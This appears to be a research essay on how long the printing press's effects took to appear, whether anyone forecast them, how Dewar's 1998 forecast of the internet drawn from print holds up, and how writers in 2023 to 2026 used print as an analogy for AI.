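| Lower prices | Rome and Venice, 1468 to 1488 | 20 to 40 | Bussi, 1468 |
| New page layout | Printed leaf numbers in 1470; page numbers common by about 1550 | 20 to 100 | None |
| Religious division | Luther's pamphlets and the first Protestant towns, 1518 to 1525 | About 70 | Berthold, 1485, in part |
| City growth | Population figures for 1600 | 50 to 150 | None |
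| Newspapers | Strasbourg, 1605 | 155 | None |
| Learned journals | Paris and London, 1665 | 215 | None |
| Copyright | Statute of Anne, 1710 | 260 | None |
| Mass literacy | Sweden, about 1750; most of Western Europe by 1900 | 300 to 450 | Plattes, 1641, by implication |
| National income | No clear evidence; steady growth began in Britain around 1800 | 350 or more, if print was a cause | Plattes, 1641 |

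Six of the ten effects have no known forecast, though someone may have predicted any one of them without writing it down. The known forecasts all concern things that already existed, such as prices, the Church and the wealth of kingdoms, and none is about the newspaper, the learned journal or copyright, which had not yet been invented.

Several of the dates are a matter of judgement. In 1486 Venice gave the historian Marcantonio Sabellico control over the printing of his own book. If that counts as copyright, the lag for copyright falls from 260 years to 36. The date for mass literacy depends on how many people must be able to read before literacy counts as widespread. The starting point is also debatable, because the average city with a press in Dittmar's data got its first one in 1476. Counting from that year instead of 1450 would shorten every lag by 26 years.

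### Press towns after 1500

The evidence on city growth comes mainly from Dittmar's 2011 study, which used population figures for towns that had reached 5,000 inhabitants before 1800. No one has income figures for most of these towns, but population is a reasonable substitute. More people died in early modern towns than were born there, so a town could grow only by attracting migrants, who usually came for work.

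The 20-point growth advantage of towns with an early press was an average, and Dittmar found large differences between countries. The advantage was 51 points in Spain but only 4 in Germany and 2 in Italy, and Dutch press towns grew more slowly than their neighbours. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands had 70 of the 135 press towns in the comparison. When he adjusted for size, ports, rivers, universities, capitals and property rights, the overall advantage was still about 19 points.

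The study is better known for its claim that press towns grew 60 percent faster. That number apparently comes from the estimate based on distance from Mainz, which is 0.58 on a logarithmic scale. Converted properly, 0.58 is an advantage of 78 percentage points, a figure Dittmar also gives. His standard error implies a 95 percent range from about 1 percent to about 215 percent, so the estimate barely rules out no effect.

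Dittmar also found that press towns had no clear growth advantage in the fifteenth century, a large one in the sixteenth, and smaller ones in the next two that could be due to chance. Almost all of the sixteenth-century advantage came from ports. A port with a press grew about four times as much as a port without one, while inland press towns had only a slight advantage, which could also be due to chance. The port result fits Dittmar's explanation that people learned to trade from print, but it needs some caution because only 16 ports in the sample had an early press.

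### Merchants' manuals

The earliest known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young men going into business. It and hundreds of later manuals taught readers to work out exchange rates, interest and shares of profit. In 1494 Luca Pacioli published the first printed account of double-entry bookkeeping. Gaspar Nicolas, who wrote the first Portuguese arithmetic book in 1519, said his country needed arithmetic to deal with the merchants of India, Persia and Ethiopia.

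Books were expensive to send overland, which helps explain why a local press could matter. Sending 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

To test whether the manuals caused growth, Dittmar traced more than 7,000 printing firms in *New media, firms, ideas, and growth* (2013) and looked for owners who had died early. After an owner's death, his firm usually printed much less, but rivals and newcomers more than made up the difference, so the city's total output rose. *New media, competition and growth* (2015) reports that business education had a "uniquely strong" link with city growth. Dittmar and Seabold again used printers' deaths to confirm the link in *New media and competition*.

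In their 2017 draft, Dittmar and Seabold found that the deaths of men who printed merchants' manuals affected later city growth, while the deaths of other printers did not. Using a German biographical dictionary, they also found that the deaths of manual printers changed how many people from a town later became prominent in middle-class occupations, but only among those who were in their late teens or early adulthood when the printer died. These deaths made no difference to the number of prominent clergymen or nobles. This pattern is hard to explain unless the books taught something useful.

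*Knowledge and Growth* (Queiró 2018) extended the question to 1800, using library records of 5.5 million books from ten countries. It compared each city with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything permanent, such as a good harbour. Cities grew faster after periods when they printed more books per person. Books on technology and on business and finance had the strongest links with growth, while books on religion and literature had no reliable link.

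Queiró's results don't fully agree with Dittmar's. When Queiró separated business books from finance books, the whole effect came from finance. Accounting and commercial arithmetic, the subjects of the merchants' manuals, fell under business. The manuals may have mattered mostly in the sixteenth century, when their contents were new, or in Italy, which his data don't cover. He also had subject labels for only 12 percent of the books, so the finer divisions are less reliable than the overall result. Merchants who expected good times might also have bought more books in advance, and no comparison over time can rule that out.

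### Is distance from Mainz a fair test?

The strongest criticism of Dittmar's method is in Qiyi Charlotte Zhao's *Rethinking “Distance From”* (2023). Zhao points out that more than 120 cities in twelve modern countries had presses by 1480. A town that wanted a printer in 1490 could probably find one nearby, so its distance from Mainz should hardly have mattered. She also finds that an early press did not predict whether a town's printing trade would survive, and a shop that closed after one edition seems unlikely to have helped its town for a century.

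Her statistical objection is that towns near each other tend to be alike, so distance from almost anywhere can seem to matter. She ran 100,000 simulations of an invention spreading from one place on an imaginary map. In 94 percent of them, distance from another, randomly chosen place seemed to predict who adopted it. She found the same problem in real data on the Reformation. Distance from Wittenberg predicts which German cities became Protestant, but so does distance from 24 of the 25 other places she tried. When she measured distance from Rome, nearer cities appeared more likely to become Protestant.

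Zhao re-ran the Wittenberg studies but not Dittmar's growth estimates. Dittmar's own check, in which only distance from Mainz gave a significant result, makes those estimates somewhat less vulnerable to Zhao's criticism. His estimate using distance from Paris was an absurd −14, which suggests that this distance hardly predicted which towns had presses. But the Mainz result only just passes the usual threshold for significance, so the difference between Mainz and the other cities could be partly luck. Rubin's study of printing and Protestantism also relies on distance from Mainz and has the same weakness.

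Skilled craftsmen are another possible explanation for the growth of press towns. *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, 2019) found that towns with early public clocks were more likely to get early presses, probably because clocks and presses both needed such craftsmen. They might have helped a town grow even without printing. Press towns did grow about a fifth faster after 1500, probably in part because of merchants' manuals, but the 60 percent figure is much less secure.

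### Missing from the national accounts

Economists have looked for an effect of printing on whole economies and have not found one. Gregory Clark, whom Dittmar cites, calls the effect on productivity "unmeasurably small". Even if households spent half a percent of their income on books, a generous guess for 1500, a two-thirds fall in book prices would have given them a one-time saving of only a third of one percent of their income.

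A larger effect would have to come from how people used the knowledge in the books. Dittmar thinks there was such an effect, and calculates that printing accounted for between 18 and 68 percent of city growth from 1500 to 1600. But this calculation assumes that press towns did not grow by attracting migrants who would otherwise have moved to other towns. Also, only about one European in ten lived in a town of that size, so cities could have boomed while a country's average income barely changed.

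Italy had 56 of Dittmar's 205 press cities, more than any other country, yet Paolo Malanima estimates that income per head in northern and central Italy was lower in 1800 than in 1450. Stephen Broadberry and his colleagues estimate that income per head in England was little higher in 1650 than in 1450.

If printing helped start the Industrial Revolution, it took a long time. In Queiró's records, religious books made up as much as 80 percent of output in the first decade of printing, and books on technology became common only after 1750. Yet the link between books and city growth was weak in the second half of the eighteenth century, when industrialisation was beginning. In the abstract that appeared on Marginal Revolution, Zhao suggests that printing's real contribution to economic development may have been the greater variety of books. National income figures would not show that directly.

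In a VoxEU column, Dittmar compares this puzzle with one about computers, which had no visible effect on productivity figures until the mid-1990s. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but economists waited only a few decades to see the effect of computers. Plattes was still expecting printing to make kingdoms rich in 1641, almost two centuries after it began.

### Why most people still couldn't read

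Printing made books affordable to many more people within fifty years, but most of them still could not read. The economic historian Robert Allen compiled these estimates of adult literacy.

| Country | About 1500 | About 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 10% | 68% |
| England | 6% | 53% |
| France | 7% | 37% |
| Germany | 6% | 35% |
| Italy | 9% | 22% |
| Poland | 6% | 21% |
| Spain | 9% | 20% |

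The figures for 1500 are little better than educated guesses. Those for 1800 mostly count people who could sign their names, usually in a marriage register. Schools taught reading before writing, so these counts probably leave out many people who could read, especially women. Signature counts are more useful for tracking change within one country. In France, 29 percent of men and 14 percent of women signed in the late 1680s, and a century later 47 percent of men and 27 percent of women did. By 1840, about two-thirds of English grooms and half of brides could sign. Italy's first national census, in 1861, found that about three-quarters of the population could not read.

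Early books were also poorly suited to new readers. Some 72 percent of those printed before 1501 were in Latin. Schools were slow to get printed books of any kind. Thomas Platter, who herded goats in Switzerland as a boy and began formal schooling at 18, attended a school in the 1510s where nine teachers lectured at once in the same room. Dittmar quotes his recollection that nobody had printed books, so pupils had to write down the text from dictation before anyone could explain it. This was more than sixty years after Gutenberg. (Platter later became a printer himself.)

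The price of a book was only a small part of the cost of learning to read. Someone had to pay a teacher, and a farming family lost a child's work. A ploughman who learned to read could not expect to earn more. Parents in trading towns had better reasons to pay for schooling, because a boy who could read and calculate might become a clerk.

Sweden shows how much the spread of reading depended on an authority requiring it. A church law of 1686 required everyone to learn to read, and the clergy tested people household by household. By about 1750 most Swedes could read, although the country had few schools and many of them could not write. Elsewhere, governments mostly left literacy to parents and the churches for much longer. England made schooling compulsory only in 1880, and France in 1882.

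In 1485, Berthold of Mainz worried about uneducated men and women reading Scripture for themselves, but most Germans still couldn't read it three hundred years later.

### Eisenstein's revolution and its critics

Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known case that printing transformed European thought. In the opening chapter of *The Printing Revolution*, she complains that historians kept calling the press momentous without explaining what it had changed. She linked printing to the Renaissance, the Reformation and modern science.

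Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that earlier revivals of ancient learning had faded because manuscripts were scattered, lost or badly copied, and that the Renaissance lasted because printers had made too many copies of its texts for a single fire to destroy. In her account, printing also spread Luther's quarrel too widely for the Church to contain, and it let astronomers compare several authorities at one desk. In 1563 the young Tycho Brahe watched Jupiter and Saturn draw close together and checked the date against printed tables. The old tables were wrong by about a month, and the newer ones, which used Copernicus's work, by several days. He decided that astronomy needed better observations and spent most of his life making them.

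Eisenstein wrote that a full century passed after Gutenberg before the outlines of new pictures of the world began to appear. Copernicus published his theory that the Earth moves around the Sun in 1543, which fits her timing. She also admitted that these effects are hard to prove. Historians can estimate how many books printers made, but they have to infer how the additional books changed people's thinking.

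Other historians think Elizabeth Eisenstein made the break between manuscript and print too sharp. David McKitterick, in *Print, Manuscript and the Search for Order* (2003), describes a slow adjustment that lasted into the nineteenth century. Printers corrected sheets while the press was running, owners finished books by hand, and libraries were slow to treat manuscripts and printed books as different things. Anthony Grafton objected that humanists had been finding and correcting ancient texts for generations before they had a press. Petrarch (1304–1374) did as much as anyone to start that work.

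Printing therefore can't have caused the Renaissance, though it may have kept it going. Eisenstein's case is stronger for astronomy, where Tycho could find the error only because he had rival tables to compare. Even there, Copernicus first circulated his theory in a handwritten summary, about thirty years before he printed it.

Eisenstein and the gradualists disagree more about what caused new ways of thinking than about when they appeared. Both date them to long after the first presses. But if print was one of several causes, a forecaster would have needed to predict the others too.

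### China and Korea

Printing existed in East Asia centuries before Gutenberg. Chinese craftsmen were carving pages into wooden blocks by about 700, and the earliest surviving dated printed book is a Buddhist text from 868. Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in the 1040s. Koreans were casting metal type by the thirteenth century, and the oldest surviving book they printed with it dates from 1377, more than seventy years before the Gutenberg Bible.

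Carved blocks suited Chinese better than movable type, which required thousands of different characters. A Chinese printer could also store the blocks, print twenty copies, and print twenty more when those had sold, while a European printer had to find several hundred buyers at once. Printing changed Chinese education by supplying candidates for the civil service examinations with the texts they had to learn. But Joseph McDermott, a historian of the Chinese book, argues that printed books did not overtake manuscripts until the sixteenth century, even in the rich lower Yangzi region. By the most generous count, print took about 35 years to overtake manuscripts in Europe and about 800 in China.

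In Korea the royal government ran the main type foundries and printed mostly small editions for officials and scholars, with little commercial competition. King Sejong introduced a simple alphabet in the 1440s, while Gutenberg was still experimenting, but educated Koreans kept writing in classical Chinese. Metal type and a simple alphabet were not enough to produce a mass market for books.

Low prices weren't enough to cause a religious split, either. The Jesuit Matteo Ricci, who lived in China from the 1580s, was astonished by how many books people had and how little they paid for them. But China had no single church with authority like the pope's for cheap pamphlets to split. Europe had such a church, hundreds of printers competing for customers, and many rival rulers who could protect a rebel. Any of these might have been essential, but historians can't tell which from so few cases with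 so many differences between them.

In 1588, about two hundred years before Condorcet, Montaigne wrote that China had had printing a thousand years before Europe. He exaggerated by a few centuries, but anyone who read him had a reason to doubt that the press alone would remake a society.

### Why some effects came sooner

The quickest effects needed little except printers who wanted to make money. A workman who had learned the trade in Mainz could set up shop in another town once he found a backer. He could make a smaller, cheaper book without anyone's permission. Page layout took longer to standardize because printers in different towns had to settle on the same conventions, and readers had to start expecting them.

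Weekly newspapers depended on the post to bring fresh news every week, which no printer could count on in 1470. According to Evonomics, postal services improved across Europe during the sixteenth century, helping distant merchants write to one another regularly. Carolus filled his Strasbourg paper with reports that came by post. Learned journals also needed the post, along with enough people doing experiments to write for them and buy them. Henry Oldenburg, who founded the *Philosophical Transactions*, drew heavily on letters he received as secretary of the Royal Society.

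Copyright needed a legislature and a book trade rich enough to lobby it, and the London booksellers had little reason to do so until the licensing laws lapsed. Mass literacy needed thousands of teachers, and usually a government or church willing to require it. National income depended on so many other things, from coal to banking, that nobody can say how long the press alone would have taken to raise it.

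Religious division is harder to fit into this account. The presses, pedlars and preachers were all in place by 1500, and Luther's pamphlets spread almost as soon as they appeared. Zhao looked at those that were printed both within 400 kilometres of Wittenberg and farther away. More than four-fifths appeared in both areas in the same year, and the average delay was about a month. The seventy-year lag was therefore mostly due to the time before the quarrel began. An observer in 1500 could have seen that mass literacy would be slow, because it needed schools that nobody had built, but had no comparable way to tell when a quarrel like Luther's would begin.

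## A 1998 forecast of the internet drawn from print, scored

In *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, Dewar (1998), a researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the history of print to forecast the internet's effects. He expected changes as dramatic as those in Europe after Gutenberg. RAND had paid for four weeks' work on a topic of his choice, and he called the result "speculation of the highest order". But he gave figures for two of his claims and dated them to 2010, so readers can check them, unlike Condorcet's.

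### From one-to-many to many-to-many

Dewar sorted media by how many people can send a message and how many can receive it. He argued that printing was the first true one-to-many medium, in which a small group can reach a very large one fairly quickly, and that networked computers were the first true many-to-many medium, in which everyone in a large group can reach everyone else. He also argued that nothing in between had changed communication as much. He attributed print's effects to its being one-to-many, so he expected the network to have effects on a similar scale.

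Both claims to be first depend heavily on the word "true". Preachers addressed crowds long before Gutenberg, and in the mid-1920s anyone could buy a radio transmitter. In his notes, Dewar set radio aside because scarce airwaves and government rules had kept it from catching on, and he admitted that public speaking or writing might have a better claim than print to be the first one-to-many medium. His definitions left him with only one earlier case to learn from.

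He then compared how people had handled knowledge before print, after it, and on the network. He promised five parallels but developed four.

- **Preserving, updating and spreading knowledge:** manuscripts gave way to books, and books might give way to "Internet books" that readers could correct at any time.
- **Retrieving it:** people had relied on memory aids, then on indexes, and could now search a whole text for any word.
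- **Owning it:** attribution gave way to copyright, and for the next step Dewar wrote only three question marks.
- **Acquiring it:** listeners became readers, and readers might become "users" who explored a subject and put questions to other people.

Dewar said outright that the parallels were not predictions, so they get no verdict. The Internet book resembles Wikipedia, which began in 2001, especially as he thought a large group of people would have to build it. But his main example was something members of online discussion groups were already doing, which was writing and revising shared lists of frequently asked questions.

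Dewar's last argument was that unintended consequences had dominated the age of print. Erasmus wanted to correct the text of the Bible, and Copernicus wanted to correct an astronomy book and help reform the calendar. In Dewar's account, which follows Eisenstein, both helped to overturn what they had set out to repair. ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, had also surprised its makers. They built it so that researchers could share distant computers, but by its second year the researchers were using it mainly for electronic mail.

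### American homes in 2010

Dewar forecast that about 50 percent of American households would have a computer by 2010 and that 30 percent would be online. He called these projections deliberately conservative, because he only needed to show that the network would be too widespread to disappear.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Households With a Computer and Internet Use* (2010) has survey results from 1984 to 2009. The October 2010 results are in *New Commerce Department Report Shows Broadband Adoption Rises but Digital Divide Persists* (2011), a news release from NTIA, the government's telecommunications agency.

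| Share of US households | Dewar's figure for "today" | 1997 survey | 2000 survey | Dewar's forecast for 2010 | 2010 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a computer | 28% | 36.6% | 51.0% | 50% | 77% |
| Using the internet at home | 11% | 18.0% | 41.5% | 30% | 71% |

Dewar's starting figures were already out of date, and households passed both of his marks about ten years early. The share online had reached 26.2 percent by December 1998, according to survey results on York University's *The Digital Divide* (2006), so it probably passed 30 percent during 1999. By 2010 the share was more than twice his forecast, and the gap of 41 percentage points came to nearly 50 million of the country's roughly 119 million households. Changes in question wording between surveys could hardly explain a gap this large.

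A straight line through the census figures for 1984 and 1993 reaches 51 percent in 2010, almost exactly Dewar's forecast for computers. His conservative forecast therefore amounted to assuming that growth would not speed up, but it already had. Ownership rose about twice as fast between 1993 and 1997 as it had between 1984 and 1993, and a line through the 1993 and 1997 figures reaches 81 percent in 2010, much closer to the true figure. Dewar probably wrote too early to use the 1997 survey, since his latest dated source is from the same month as the survey.

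As estimates, both figures were right in direction but too low. If he meant them only as minimums, they were correct and high enough for his argument, but too low to be much use to a newspaper or record company planning for 2010.

Dewar also correctly expected computers and internet connections to be most common among White and Asian households, richer people and college graduates. In 2010, 81 percent of Asian households and 72 percent of White ones had broadband, compared with 57 percent of Hispanic and 55 percent of Black households. So did 93 percent of households with incomes above $100,000, but only 43 percent of those below $25,000. Dewar was predicting that a gap that already existed when he wrote would continue.

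Dewar based these forecasts on recent trends in computing, not on the history of print, and compared the result with telephones, which had taken 75 years to reach half of American homes. His most precise forecasts therefore don't test the comparison with print.

### Copyright, decades and surprises

Dewar wrote that "copyrighting will not work on networked computers". He took the idea from John Perry Barlow, a campaigner for online freedom, who expected ethics and encryption to largely replace copyright law. For some years this looked right. Napster opened in 1999 and let millions of people swap songs for free, and American record companies' yearly revenue fell by more than half by the mid-2010s. But Napster shut down in 2001 after losing in court, and many listeners later moved to paid subscription services. These services use encryption, but they also depend on licences that would be worth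 little without copyright law.

The forecast was right that copying would become much harder to stop, but it overstated the effect on copyright, which kept working well enough to support large businesses. The history of print could have made Dewar more cautious, since Venetian privileges were also widely violated, yet printers kept applying for them. Dewar himself noted that copyright had evolved slowly, and he concluded that the outcome was very uncertain.

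He drew more directly on print when he wrote that the full effects of the information age would take decades to appear. This is too vague to judge because he did not say how to recognise the full effects. The comparison with print would also have supported almost any delay, since lower prices took about 20 years and mass literacy took more than 300. It was still sensible advice against summing up the internet in 1998, six years before Facebook opened.

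Dewar's forecast that unintended consequences would dominate is also too vague, because when millions of people use a network for their own purposes, its designers did not intend most of what happens on it. He listed some specific harms, including viruses, junk messages and people who posted an enemy's address so that others would harass the enemy. One program answered any message containing the word "Turkey" or "Armenia" with propaganda about the Armenian genocide. But he was describing what people already did in the 1990s, and he did not forecast how common these harms would become.

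Later readers have made Dewar's list sound more prophetic than it was. Nextgov's 2019 essay *Our Predictions About the Internet Are Probably Wrong* includes get-rich schemes from Nigeria among the scams he noted. His paper mentions chain letters but not Nigeria.

### Did countries that restrained print fall behind?

Dewar advised governments to regulate the internet as little as possible, arguing that "those countries that regulated the printing press least gained the most". He cited China, where thousands of characters made movable type impractical, and Korea, where scholars clung to Chinese script. He added that Islamic empires had suppressed the press until the nineteenth century, and that Catholic censorship had left scientific printing largely to the Protestant Dutch.

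Dewar himself says that something other than regulation held printing back in China and Korea. The Islamic case is also weak, since nobody has produced the text of the supposed Ottoman bans, so the argument rests on the contrast within Europe.

The difficulty there is confounding, where a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. The Dutch Republic had a weak central government, so censors struggled to enforce their rules. But it also had busy ports, rich merchants and a public that learned to read unusually early, so it might have prospered even under stricter printing laws. Italy had stricter censors, but also suffered plague and economic decline. England fits Dewar's rule badly, because it had licensing laws and still produced Newton.

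The cases are also not independent, so Dewar had less evidence than his list suggests. He compared three failures, China, Korea and the Islamic empires, with the same success, western Europe. If something other than lightly regulated printing explains Europe's rise, all three comparisons fail. Catholic countries shared a Church and often its lists of banned books. The Dutch gained partly because French kings banned books that Dutch printers could then sell to French readers. They would have lost some of that trade if France had relaxed its rules, so their success can't show what would happen if every country relaxed theirs.

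Becker and colleagues' study of the banned-book lists is better evidence and gives some reason to be wary of banning ideas. But it has little bearing on laws against online fraud, or on copyright, which is itself a form of regulation.

Dewar's advice implied that the countries with the fewest internet rules would gain the most. This forecast is too vague to judge, because he did not say how to measure rules or gains. The United States regulated lightly and produced most of the largest internet companies. China censored heavily and produced Alibaba and Tencent, partly because its controls kept foreign rivals out. China's success is evidence against a simple link between fewer rules and larger gains, though nobody knows how it would have done with an open network.

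Dewar returned to the subject in 2007 with Peng Hwa Ang, a communications scholar, in *The cultural consequences of printing and the internet*. They acknowledged that other people had compared the internet with radio, the telephone, television and the video recorder, but still thought print was the better guide. Part of their reasoning was that if the internet had anywhere near as much impact as print, getting policy right early could be crucial. This conditional argument is more cautious than Dewar's language in 1998. But it is not a reason to forecast from print rather than the telephone, because the size of the internet's impact was one of the things they needed to forecast.

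### Graham's objection to the comparison

In 2016 the literary scholar Elyse Graham argued that people who make comparisons with the printing press tend to assume, without saying so, that technology follows its own logic and changes society in sudden leaps. Most media historians reject that idea. A press is a small machine, but people use it to stand for a whole system of trade, schools, laws and habits. The historian Leo Marx had made a similar point about railways, which needed large companies, trained workers and standard time zones as well as engines. Someone who says that the press changed Europe may therefore be crediting the machine with the effects of almost any part of that system.

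Graham thinks the comparison lasts partly because it sells. Publishers put Gutenberg in the titles of books that argue for gradual change, and technology companies attract investors by promising a revolution. This helps explain why the comparison is so common, but it doesn't show that the comparison is wrong.

Her main objection applies to part of Dewar's paper. He accepted that change has many causes, and he usually wrote that networks "enable" things. But in his central argument, he inferred how much a medium will change society directly from how it connects people. Korea had metal type before Europe but no comparable upheaval, which is a problem for that argument.

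Her criticism does not rule out a more limited kind of comparison. When copying becomes cheaper, people make more unauthorised copies, and owners then ask for legal protection, as printers did in Venice and record companies did after Napster. We can check each step without assuming that machines have a logic of their own, because we can identify who has to act and why. Dewar's parallels about indexes and corrections are mostly of this kind, unlike his claim that networks would transform society as deeply as print did.

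### Long-range forecasts in general

Other long-range forecasts are also hard to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies that had checked large sets of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He concluded that these studies offered few useful lessons, because many forecasts were too vague, few came with probabilities, and researchers usually had no simple method to compare them with.

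One of his examples is a 1964 forecast that a "central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If the internet counts as such a facility, the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is much easier to check (the true number was about 6.1 billion). Dewar's household figures are also easy to check, but he gave no probabilities, so nobody can measure his calibration.

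*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) avoided several of these problems. It used forecasts that Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The participants gave the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away.

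The researchers scored each answer by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The result is a Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. Answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

| Topic | Experts' average score | Non-experts' average score |
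|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Experts on nuclear weapons clearly did better than other forecasters. In forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead, they also beat a simple rule that gave every country the same probability, even though the researchers set that probability using the true rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. When experts thought a new nuclear power more likely than not, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others. On borders, expertise made no significant difference, and accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast with longer forecasts as it did on nuclear weapons.

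Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that 65 percent of all the answers were zero, partly because the scale had no option between zero and 10 percent. They also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Their results show that people can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead with real skill, but don't show how often they do.

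Home computer ownership was also changing fairly gradually, with a record to extrapolate from, so it was reasonable to forecast it in 1998. A test of whether studying print improves forecasts would have required asking a group of people the same dated questions that year, after a randomly chosen half had read Eisenstein.

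## Print as a guide to the effects of AI, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within four months writers were citing the printing press in arguments about AI, much as Dewar had in arguments about the internet. They agreed that print had mattered enormously but drew different lessons from it. Some concluded that nobody can foresee what AI will do. Others expected its effects to take decades, or to depend on whether people build something like editors and libel laws for it.

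### Radical agnosticism and the alien starship

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that no one at the beginning of printing "had any real idea of the changes it would bring", and that no one can predict the medium- or long-term effects of AI either. He thought people could forecast the short term, though imperfectly. He recommended "radical agnosticism", by which he meant treating every specific scenario as unlikely, including AI destroying humanity.

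Cowen's best argument is that the longer people reason about the future from scratch, the gloomier they get, because a disaster is easier to describe than all the ways a complicated society might hold together. Baillet fits this well. In 1685 he could easily picture a second fall of Rome, but the indexes and journals already helping readers cope seemed too ordinary to prevent it.

Cowen is mostly right about the history, since most of print's larger effects have no known forecast. But "any real idea" is too strong, because several early observers correctly predicted the direction of a direct effect.

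The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander soon replied on Astral Codex Ten with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea how something will go, it will be fine. He imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what to expect.

Alexander also criticized two ways of getting from ignorance to a low probability. One is to point out that none of about a hundred major inventions has killed everyone. He answered that a more intelligent species has succeeded its ancestor perhaps a dozen times, and each time the ancestor died out. Choosing one of these comparisons over the other requires an argument. The other way is to list a hundred possible outcomes and give each 1 percent, which fails because the outcomes are not equally likely and anyone can make the list longer.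 He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 percent.

Alexander is right that calling a danger "distant" is an estimate, and that someone who knows nothing about the danger can't make one. But he also wrote that a statement we know nothing about should get a probability of 50 percent, which has the same problem he had just found in the list of a hundred outcomes. Someone who knew nothing about AI would have to give 50 percent each to the claims that it will shrink the Catholic Church, enlarge it and leave it the same size, although the three probabilities can't total more than 100 percent.

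He was also a little unfair to Cowen, who expected a lot of bad disruption and had other reasons for going ahead, such as America's lead in AI. Print can't settle their argument about extinction, because nobody had reason to think movable type might kill everyone.

### Editors, libel laws and markets

Farrell, Gopnik and two colleagues (2025), from political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, argued in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that a chatbot is more like print or a market than like a mind. Shalizi (2025), the statistician in the group, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from one person to another.

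Companies train a language model on an enormous body of human writing to estimate which words are likely to come next. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application therefore draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues compare such a model to a market price, which compresses what many buyers and sellers know into one number and leaves out most of the detail.

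They infer that the effects of AI will depend on the institutions people build around it. Editors, peer review and libel laws tempered the effects of print, and each took sustained effort by people inside and outside the trade. The history of print supports this, although those people often had other aims, as did the London booksellers who lobbied for the Statute of Anne.

Farrell and colleagues also expect a fight between the people who produce information and the firms that distribute it. Each side needs the other but gains by getting the other's contribution cheaply. Farrell and colleagues think the concentrated ownership of AI makes the problem worse. The fight started much sooner than it did with print. Luther got nothing when he complained to Nuremberg about his stolen manuscript, but in September 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors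 whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

Their claim that large models are not agents, and that making them bigger won't change this, has held up poorly. By late 2026 people were giving models software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But their argument about institutions doesn't depend on that claim. In *AI as social technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi wrote that the consequences of AI can't be predicted, but that researchers can map them as they happen. Cowen held a similar view of prediction, but he wanted to go ahead with AI, while they want social scientists and computer scientists to start measuring its effects.

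Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission and author of the communications history *From Gutenberg to Google*, has argued that governments should regulate the effects of AI instead of the technology itself. The history of print partly supports this. Francis I banned the printing press and gave up after about six weeks, whereas laws against specific harms, such as libel and unauthorised copying, lasted. But regulators who wait for an effect must let some harm happen first. People could tolerate that with misprints, but it is a poor plan for irreversible harms.

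### Decades or months?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy and society "on the timescale of decades". "Normal" here includes technologies as important as electricity, to which they compare AI. They divide the path from invention to impact into four stages: researchers improve models, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change. Better models do little to speed up the last stage. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of the delay are well known.

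A follow-up guide to "AI as Normal Technology", published in the newsletter of the same name, warned against confusing access with use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. OpenAI had offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, for almost a year before even 1 percent of users tried them on a given day. In one survey, the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11 percent in 2023 and 12 percent in 2024.

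This matches the history of print. Presses reached more than 120 cities within thirty years, but most Europeans remained unable to read for another three centuries. In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge* (2025), the historian Sonja Drimmer attacks the slogan in her title, which people now use to sell AI. She explains part of the reason for the delay, which is that a press needed paper, roads, boats and people who could already read.

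Drimmer's list also suggests why AI has spread faster than print did. ChatGPT's first users could already read and had phones and internet connections, so they didn't have to wait for schools or a postal service, and more than a billion people were using AI within about four years. Uses that depend on courts, hospitals and employers have spread more slowly, because these institutions still work at roughly their old pace. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore more convincing about laws and organisations than about what a person can do alone with a phone.

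The comparison also depends on which date counts as the start of the computer or AI revolution. In *all iterations of the same one fundamental technological change*, Raven quotes the historian Ada Palmer, who says people in Silicon Valley ask her whether they have had six Gutenberg revolutions in a row. She tells them there has been one, the computer, and that the internet, social media and generative AI are its later stages, as newspapers were for print. On her dating, AI in 2026 is like print several decades after Gutenberg. If the revolution began with ChatGPT, AI in 2026 is like print in 1454, when Gutenberg had not yet finished printing his Bible. The choice of starting date shifts any forecast based on print's lags by decades.

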